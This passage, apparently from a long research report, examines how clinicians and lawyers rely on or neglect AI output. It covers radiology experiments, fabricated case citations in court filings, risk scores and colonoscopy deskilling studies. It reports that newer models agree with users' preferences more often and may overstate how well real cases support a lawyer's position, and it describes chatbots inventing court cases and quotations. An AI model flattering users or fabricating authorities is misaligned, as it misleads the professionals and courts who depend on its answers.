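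Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the same mammograms without AI. The gap of about 26 points between the least and most experienced when the AI was wrong could therefore arise because novices defer more, because they are worse at rating those images, or both. In the Munich study, which tested readers with and without AI, inexperience affected how readers responded to the AI rather than what they could see without it. Without AI, residents were as likely as experts to dismiss the spots that the software had falsely flagged. With AI, the residents became much less certain and the experts did not change.

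When the AI raised a false alarm, many residents moved only from certainty that there was no aneurysm to some doubt. Their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but the fall was not statistically significant. The doubt was still enough to raise the number of false alarms for which they proposed follow-up MRI scans, from nine without AI to 21 of the 30 with it. However, they found every real aneurysm with AI and only 69% without it. With three readers in each group, one unusually credulous or sceptical resident could shift these figures considerably.

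The chest X-ray experiment included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each had two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both cases right and 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. The rest must have got one right, so radiologists were correct in about 50% of these cases and the others in about 38%. Accuracy was about 40 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 38 points higher among the others. Radiologists were therefore more accurate than the others by a similar margin whether the advice was right or wrong.

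*Do as AI say* calls physicians who got every wrongly advised case wrong "susceptible", which suggests a stable trait, but each physician had only two such cases, too few to show one. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, about a quarter would miss both by chance, close to the 28% in the experiment. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39%, compared with the actual 42%.

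Faulty AI also misled experts in an experiment on skin cancer. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) changed the AI's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever the AI had been right. Both novices and experts then did worse than without AI. The least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 chest conditions with and without AI. AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, but years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and skill without AI did not reliably predict which. The size of the AI's errors mattered more than any of these factors.

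Yu and colleagues also show how researchers can mistakenly conclude that weaker radiologists benefit most from AI. A radiologist who scores badly without AI through bad luck will probably score better on the next reading, whether or not AI helps. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. When they measured the two on separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant. Researchers who sort clinicians by their unaided scores need to guard against this error.

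These results are compatible with Dratsch's. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong predictions together, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked at wrong suggestions separately. A novice who gains more than an expert when the AI is right and loses more when it is wrong could end up with the same net benefit. All of Yu's participants were also qualified radiologists, so the study offers little evidence on how a radiologist compares with someone from outside the specialty.

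In two more recent studies, AI misled students more than qualified staff. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The students also trusted AI more. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* compared how medical students and primary care doctors diagnosed ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a score above 1 means the AI tended to mislead people towards the wrong diagnosis. Medical students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years of experience 1.2, those with six to ten years 1.1, and those with at least 11 years 0.9.

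But the medical students were also more likely to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was right. An index of this tendency fell from 1.1 among students to 0.68 among the most experienced doctors. The students seem to have been worse at judging when to trust the AI, rather than simply too trusting, so a warning to be more sceptical could have led them to reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

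### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, and it was common in the experiments above. When Dratsch's AI suggested the right category, radiologists at every level chose a different one for about a fifth of the mammograms. The dermatologists who used CORA kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where CORA's answer was right. They gave up a right answer because of wrong advice only 17 times.

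In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

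The average combines gains and losses. AI helped when its prediction was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray.

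An invented example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The correct odds are then 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. If an AI raises an alarm because of the same shadow, the alarm adds no information. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16 to 9, or 64%. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight might multiply the odds by only two and reach 8 to 9, or 47%, which is still too high.

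In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the AI's predictions too little weight would, on its own, only reduce the benefit of AI, but double counting can make some decisions worse than they would have been without AI. This helps to reconcile their findings with the experiments on automation bias, because radiologists can undervalue an AI's predictions overall and still rely too heavily on particular ones.

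The form of the advice may matter as well. Agarwal's participants saw probabilities, while Dratsch's saw a single suggested category, which is easier to adopt outright. Agarwal's study also used an image classifier published in 2019, so its radiologists may have lost less by discounting the advice than they would with a better system today. In a 2025 editorial, the physician Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both Yu's and Agarwal's studies, argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) that the profession was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

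Experts may be especially likely to rely too little on AI. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* cites experiments in which experienced clinicians largely ignored AI when they were confident, while inexperienced ones were more likely to accept output that contradicted their first decision. Confidence protects experts from a bad system's errors, but it could also lead them to ignore correct advice.

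### What this means for substitution

Less experienced reviewers seem to have lower catch rates. The direction is fairly consistent, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It was about 26 points between the least and most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment and about 13 points between radiologists and other physicians in the X-ray experiment. The Munich study found a 40-point gap in how often readers confidently dismissed false alarms, but this is not quite a catch rate, because a reader who is only fairly sure that a finding is harmless may still make the right decision. Chanda and colleagues reported accuracy by experience but not resistance to wrong advice, so their study doesn't provide an estimate for LLMs.

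As the AI improves, failing to catch its errors lowers average accuracy less. With Dratsch's figures and an AI that is right 70% of the time, inexperienced readers would rate 61.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 71.3%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would rate 76.7% and 80.5% correctly. But the more accurate AI would still make 500 errors in 10,000 mammograms. Inexperienced readers would leave about 400 of them uncorrected, and very experienced readers about 270. Both numbers would be higher if complacency set in.

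The X-ray experiment raises a different problem, since physicians outside radiology often rejected correct advice. Even when the advice was right, they were about 15 points behind the radiologists, which suggests that recognizing a right answer takes some knowledge. A better AI would do little to close a gap of this kind unless these physicians also became more willing to follow it.

Some evidence also supports replacing skilled staff with less skilled staff who use AI. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, AI improved the accuracy of clinicians with low competence by 17%, compared with 6% for highly competent ones. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, above the 86.3% that expert dermatologists reached with AI. The generalists'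 specificity fell by 6.3%, so they also raised more false alarms. These studies used selected images rather than patients as they arrive at a clinic. A systematic review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many had only one reader at a given level of experience.

A novice who follows a mostly accurate AI will improve a great deal on average while failing to catch many of its mistakes. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, gave more weight to the mistakes and concluded that AI tools were better suited to senior or specialist clinicians, who know enough to disagree with them. An employer could reasonably conclude the opposite if the AI is very accurate, its errors are mild, and the realistic alternative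 is a novice working without help.

The least trained reviewers in these comparisons were medical or radiography students, so we can only guess whether the results apply to administrative staff such as the medical summariser in London. It is also unclear how much more of the AI's errors reviewers would catch with extra training. In Dratsch's experiment, moderately experienced radiologists caught only five percentage points more of the errors than inexperienced ones, and most of the improvement appeared in the group with well over a decade of practice.

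## How have lawyers and judges come to rely on false AI output?

Lawyers have filed briefs that cite cases invented by AI, colleagues and supervisors have let those briefs through, and a few judges have repeated the invented cases in their own rulings. These errors are easier to check than a doubtful AI finding in radiology, which requires a radiologist to interpret the scan, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists within minutes, often for free. The best accounts of these failures come from court records, because judges often make the lawyers explain under oath who wrote what and who checked it.

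Lawyers call an LLM's plausible but false statements hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who tracks them in court decisions, told the news agency AFP that law is vulnerable because citations always have the same format, which makes them easy for an AI to fake, and because no lawyer knows every past case. Lawyers can only tell whether a citation is real by checking it, he said in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

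### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in federal court in New York. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

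The airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases. The claimant's lawyers stood by them at first and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they avoided finding out the truth and made misleading statements to the court after the cases were challenged.

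### An outline that passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented a policyholder in a dispute with her insurer. Sworn statements attached to the sanctions order from the federal trial court for central California (C.D. Cal., 2025) show how the false citations passed from person to person.

Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, the K&L Gates associate who wrote the draft, verified the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, respected its standards and believed that someone there had already checked the outline's cases. Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave general comments on the draft and presumed that someone would check the citations before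 filing. Copeland then confirmed that Ellis George would finalise and file the brief, but apparently nobody at either firm checked the outline's research.

About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. Both sides filed their briefs at the same time, so the insurer's lawyers could not warn the court first. That left only Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, to catch the errors. He found the cited authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read them. One quotation did not appear in the decision it supposedly came from, and he could not find another of the cases at all.

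Wilner emailed the lawyers about these two problems. Within about two hours they sent a new version without them and said the references had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen other AI errors remained, and the lawyers did not check these until they received a formal demand for an explanation. Keech later said he had been confident that only the two citations were affected, probably because of formatting problems during filing.

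Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the client's request for the insurer's documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that he had almost put the false material in a court order.

K&L Gates' AI policy blocked its lawyers from using specialist legal AI tools until they had completed training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The policy did not help, because the AI's output reached them in an email from a lawyer they trusted.

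Knowing the law would not necessarily have helped either. When Keech finally checked every citation, he found that most of them supported the point the brief had made. Some of the quotations were false, but they expressed familiar legal principles. Wilner accepted that the false material was close to an accurate description of the law, although he considered this a weak excuse. An experienced lawyer would have recognised the principles and had little reason to be suspicious. Expertise helped readers resist wrong advice in the radiology experiments, but it may make a false citation harder to notice when the legal principle is correct.

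### A solicitor who relied on a barrister

In England, a solicitor usually runs a case and hires a barrister to draft the legal arguments and present them in court. *Ayinde v Haringey* began as a claim that a London council should have housed a man while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior High Court judge, described what each lawyer did (Sharp, 2025, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*).

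The claimant's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, ran a small charity called Haringey Law Centre and supervised a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain. The barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, wrote and signed a statement of the claim citing five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about whether a charity owed business rates.

The law centre did not normally check barristers' citations because it had few staff, a heavy caseload and a habit of relying on barristers for specialist knowledge. Neither Amadigwe nor Hussain imagined that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. Supervisors have little inclination to check the work of someone they consider more expert than themselves, even when that person is a trainee, as in this case.

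In February 2025, the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. He also pointed out that the claim misdescribed the Housing Act, which allows but does not require a council to provide accommodation during a review. Hussain asked Forey for copies of the cases three times but received none. Forey drafted a reply that played down the citations as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it to the council in March. Amadigwe had approved it after asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we".

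A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. When the case reached Sharp two months later, she found that Hussain, the paralegal, had done nothing wrong, since she had passed every concern to the barrister or her supervisor and followed his instructions. Hussain could have searched a free database for the cases, but by the time she sent the reply, the council had already told everyone that they did not exist, and Amadigwe was the one who had to decide what to do.

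It is not certain that an LLM invented these cases. Forey denied using AI for research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. Sharp thought that either Forey had knowingly cited fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but the court did not decide which. *Ayinde* is therefore good evidence of how false citations get past a legal team, but weaker evidence of how people respond to AI.

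### False citations in judges' own orders

In a Georgia divorce case, the judge also missed the false citations. A wife had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. Freed (2025), in *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*, explains that the court refused in an order that relied on two fictitious cases cited by the husband's lawyer. US trial judges often sign orders drafted by a lawyer for the winning side, so a false citation can easily end up in a ruling.

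The problem came to light on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the husband's lawyer (Watkins, 2025). If the wife had been unable to afford an appeal, the order would probably have stood.

AI errors can also start in a judge's office. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. In later letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both judges said the drafts became public before the usual review. If so, the errors got through because that review was missed, rather than because either judge had looked at them and accepted them.

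### What the count of cases can and can't tell us

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. For a case to qualify, a court or tribunal must have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and he leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI.

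Other trackers count cases more broadly. AFP reported in June that Charlotin's database contained 59 British cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 UK cases in October. Its total is higher partly because it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and partly because it covers four more months.

To turn these counts into an error rate, a researcher would need to know how many filings lawyers and litigants had prepared with AI, and how many of those contained false material that nobody found. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives reasons to think the second number is large. People fail to spot many hallucinations, and judges don't mention all the ones they do spot. Most US decisions also come from state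 trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in searchable databases. *Shahid* began in such a court and became known because the wife appealed.

The count can even rise while the error rate falls. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain a false citation, and courts detect and record a tenth of those. The database gains 200 cases. If people file 300,000 such documents the next year and the error rate halves to 1%, the database gains 300 cases at the same detection rate, 50% more than the year before.

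The database can't provide a catch rate either, because it includes only errors that someone caught. It also reveals less about lawyers than its size suggests, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). These litigants have no colleague or supervisor to check their work.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had found 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered.

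Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over the next six months. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, and courts issued the second quarter's decisions at a steady pace, only about 700 of the added cases were decided after 17 May. The other 180 or so would be older decisions that he found late, and he will probably find more from the latest quarters too.

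It is still plausible that the error rate has fallen, because lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while recorded cases fall or stay level, the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations has probably dropped, unless courts have become less likely to notice false citations or write about them. There is no obvious reason why they would have.

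### How often legal research tools are wrong

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which tested leading legal research tools directly and found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a library of real legal documents and an LLM then writes an answer based on the results. This should make invented cases less likely, but the LLM can still misread a real case.

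Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so their figures do not mean that up to a third of answers contained an invented case. They ran their tests in 2024, and the products have changed since then.

Newer evidence from outside law suggests that invented sources are becoming rare. In an analysis covered by Nature and summarised in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers tested 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, on prompts that had exposed flaws in earlier models. The newest ones almost never cited academic sources that did not exist. The researchers published the analysis as a blog post without peer review. A model that has stopped inventing journal articles might also still invent unpublished court rulings, which are harder to find online.

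The same analysis found that newer models approve of users' preferences more often than older ones did. This could be a problem for lawyers, who often look for support for a position they have already taken. A model that tends to agree with users might cite a real case but overstate how well it supports that position.

AI output misdescribed cases as early as *Mata*, for which Charlotin's entry lists seven instances of misrepresented case law and ten of fabricated case law. As fabricated cases become rarer, the reviewer's job shifts from checking whether a case exists, which anyone with access to a database can do, to checking whether it supports the argument, which requires reading it and understanding the law. The council's solicitor in *Ayinde* did both kinds of checking when he reported that the cases could not be found and that the claim had misread the Housing Act. Better models could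 therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for less trained staff to catch, which matters for [paralegals and other non-lawyers who work with AI].

### Judges often depart from risk scores

Judges often depart from criminal risk scores, which suggests that they do not simply defer to machines. These scores are statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to offend again or miss a court date, and many US courts used them long before LLMs existed.

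Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to help them decide which people convicted of nonviolent crimes could avoid prison. The scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. But judges still used their own discretion and appeared to rely on the scores less over time. They were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

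Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge who decided whether to release people before trial received a risk score in some cases and not in others. On average, the score made little difference to the decisions.

These results don't prove that judges were wrong to ignore the scores. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, but a sentence also depends on what the defendant deserves. Many judges blame young people less for their crimes, so a judge could believe a high score and still give a short sentence. It is also hard to test whether a judge was right to disregard a pretrial score, because nobody can observe whether a person kept in jail would have returned to court.

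The contrast with false citations probably has more to do with how the information reaches judges than with how much they trust machines. A judge who receives a risk score knows that it comes from a formula and has to make a decision about the defendant anyway, so departing from the score may take no extra work. A false citation arrives in a brief that a lawyer has signed, with nothing to show that a machine wrote it. The judge can accept it by reading on, but has to search for the case to reject it. Wilner discovered the false authorities in *Lacey* because he was interested enough to look them up.

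### Automation bias or plain neglect?

Some of the people who let false citations through did not know that AI was involved, so they can't have shown automation bias in the usual sense. Vahedy and Keech relied on Copeland's reputation. Haringey Law Centre relied on its barrister and would have treated her citations the same way if they had come from a textbook. They all seem to have neglected a duty to check, and trusting a colleague made that easier.

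A Louisiana case comes closer to automation bias, because the lawyer trusted a chatbot to correct a brief after learning that the chatbot had fabricated quotations in it. AFP reports that a law clerk found the fabrications in the first draft, which Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions they came from. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. According to the judge's order, the lawyer had believed the AI's output was accurate.

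Even here, neglect could explain part of what happened. A lawyer in a hurry might hope that a draft is good enough without believing it. Lawyers who face a penalty also have a reason to say they made an honest mistake, and a judge can punish carelessness without finding out what they believed. In *Mata*, Castel found that the lawyers had avoided the truth, which suggests that by the end they suspected the cases were fake rather than trusting the machine too much.

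Lawyers' reliance on false AI output is now hard to explain by ignorance of their duty to check it. Sharp listed guidance on AI that English regulators and professional bodies had published since 2023, all of it before the events in *Ayinde*. She held that a lawyer must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research, just as a lawyer is responsible for a trainee's work. How regulators and courts divide the blame for bad AI advice is [a separate matter].

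The old habit of leaving citations unchecked may have become more dangerous with LLMs. Before them, a lawyer who did not check a colleague's citations would mostly have risked a wrong page number or an overstated summary. An invented case was probably the result of fraud. Sharp mentions a barrister who went to prison for 12 months, in a matter that did not involve AI, for deliberately arranging for a fake authority to reach a court. Lawyers who skip the check today may be no more careless than their predecessors, but an LLM can now invent a case without anyone intending it.

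An experiment could separate automation bias from neglect. Researchers would give lawyers the same legal memo containing false citations, tell some that an AI wrote it and others that a junior colleague did, and record which cases each lawyer opened. If lawyers checked the AI's memo less often, that would be evidence of automation bias. If they checked both equally rarely, neglect would be the better explanation. The chest X-ray experiment that labelled its advice in this way found no significant difference, but its physicians had no quick way to look up the answer.

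The memo should also contain real cases that it describes wrongly. A lawyer who never opens such a case has neglected to check, but one who reads a passage that contradicts the memo and still accepts the memo's account has acted more like the nurse at the dispensing cabinet. Software that automatically confirms whether a case exists would deal with much of the neglect that led to *Mata* and *Lacey*, but it wouldn't help a lawyer who has read the case and still believes the AI.

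## Do professionals lose skill when AI does part of the work?

Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes skill in reading cases, and overruling an AI on a scan takes skill in reading scans. Both skills come from practice, so if AI takes over some of that practice, reviewers could get worse at catching its errors even though their job titles and years of service stay the same. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where one study found a clear drop in unaided performance after AI was introduced and another found no significant change.

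### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Deskilling is the loss of a professional's ability through lack of practice. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire an ability because AI did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as correct. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. Expertise is also uneven, so a doctor with decades of experience may know some conditions hardly better than a trainee does.

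*Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual explanation for the loss of skill, which is that people who delegate a task have fewer chances to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. To detect the loss, researchers have to test people without AI, because AI may make up for the lost skill when they use it.

The best study design for detecting deskilling would test the same professionals unaided before and after a period of using AI, and compare them with colleagues who worked without AI over the same months. Without this comparison, a change in patients or staffing can look like a loss of skill. A before-and-after test is not enough to detect never-skilling, because trainees normally improve. Researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then test both groups without it.

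Detecting mis-skilling requires test cases on which the AI tends to make a particular mistake. Trainees who learned from a model like Jabbour's, which predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, might become more accurate overall but still overdiagnose pneumonia in old people when working without the model.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) comes close to this design. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells were cancerous. They trained on 100 images with feedback, practised with an AI, and then judged new images without AI or feedback. The AI was 94% accurate, but one version gave probabilities that were often too cautious. Practising with this version made the novices' own probabilities more realistic, so people don't always pick up an AI's faults. But every participant practised with some version of the AI, so we can't tell how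 they would have done without it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

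Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, then used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

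Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Changes in patients' age and sex can't explain much of the fall in the detection rate. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Even if the share of older patients had fallen by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have fallen by only about two. The share of men rose, which would tend to raise the rate because men have more adenomas than women. But the researchers did not know why doctors had referred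 more than a third of the patients, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Endoscopists may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of inspection times. Patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

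The results on days with AI give some support to these explanations. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, down from 28.4% unaided before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so one would expect a rate of about 36.5% with AI if the patients and the endoscopists' care had stayed the same. Something may have lowered detection both with and without AI, although the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was small enough to be chance.

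Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may instead have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had also become worse at working without it. That could explain the large gap in the trials between examinations with and without AI. It doesn't explain why detection with AI in Poland was no better than detection without it had been a few months earlier, unless the endoscopists had also become less careful when the AI was on.

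The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean after an unusually good autumn.

The endoscopists also had little time to lose a skill. The study included 734 examinations with AI, about 39 per endoscopist, and the researchers left out some others that also used AI. Each endoscopist had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. A change in attention is more plausible than a loss of ability. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest that endoscopists start to wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes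 less when AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), another letter in the same issue, proposes that endoscopists shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to the letters and asked for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

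### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

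The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, because the Norwegian registry records such polyps without waiting for a laboratory result. The experienced endoscopists found at least one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant.

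| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Timing of the later unaided examinations | AI-free days while AI was in use | After the clinics had removed AI |
| Average examinations with AI per endoscopist | About 39, plus some early ones | About 181 (experienced), 93 (inexperienced) |
| Finding counted | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
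| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9%, 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | 13% of all patients |

A moderate decline among experienced endoscopists would fit both studies, because their confidence intervals for the odds ratio overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. In Norway, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The difference between the two studies' odds ratios is also not quite statistically significant (p is about 0.07 by a simple calculation from the published intervals).

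Timing may explain part of the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears some time after people stop using AI. That would fit a change in where endoscopists direct their attention better than a loss of ability.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of skill that affected only tiny growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, although there were too few to rule out a substantial fall. Endoscopists may have become worse only at finding growths that seldom matter.

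AI did not raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate even while they used it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If they largely ignored the software, they had little reason to lose skill because of it. The study is therefore weaker evidence about professionals who come to depend on AI than its size suggests.

The inexperienced endoscopists clearly did better with AI, so they offer a better test of dependence, but other changes could hide a loss of skill. Their patients were older in the last phase than in the first, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with a low rate of polyps. Both changes would raise detection. The odds ratio of 1.03 is adjusted for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. The endoscopists also had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, although other research cited by Pedersen and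 colleagues found that trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. This comparison is also confounded by time, since endoscopists may have improved for other reasons. There is some evidence that experienced endoscopists who use AI regularly search less well on days without it, but little evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

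### Trainees

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical placements. According to EndoAI (2026), the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third received no explanation, a third correct AI explanations, and a third misleading ones that were plausible and often started from accurate facts.

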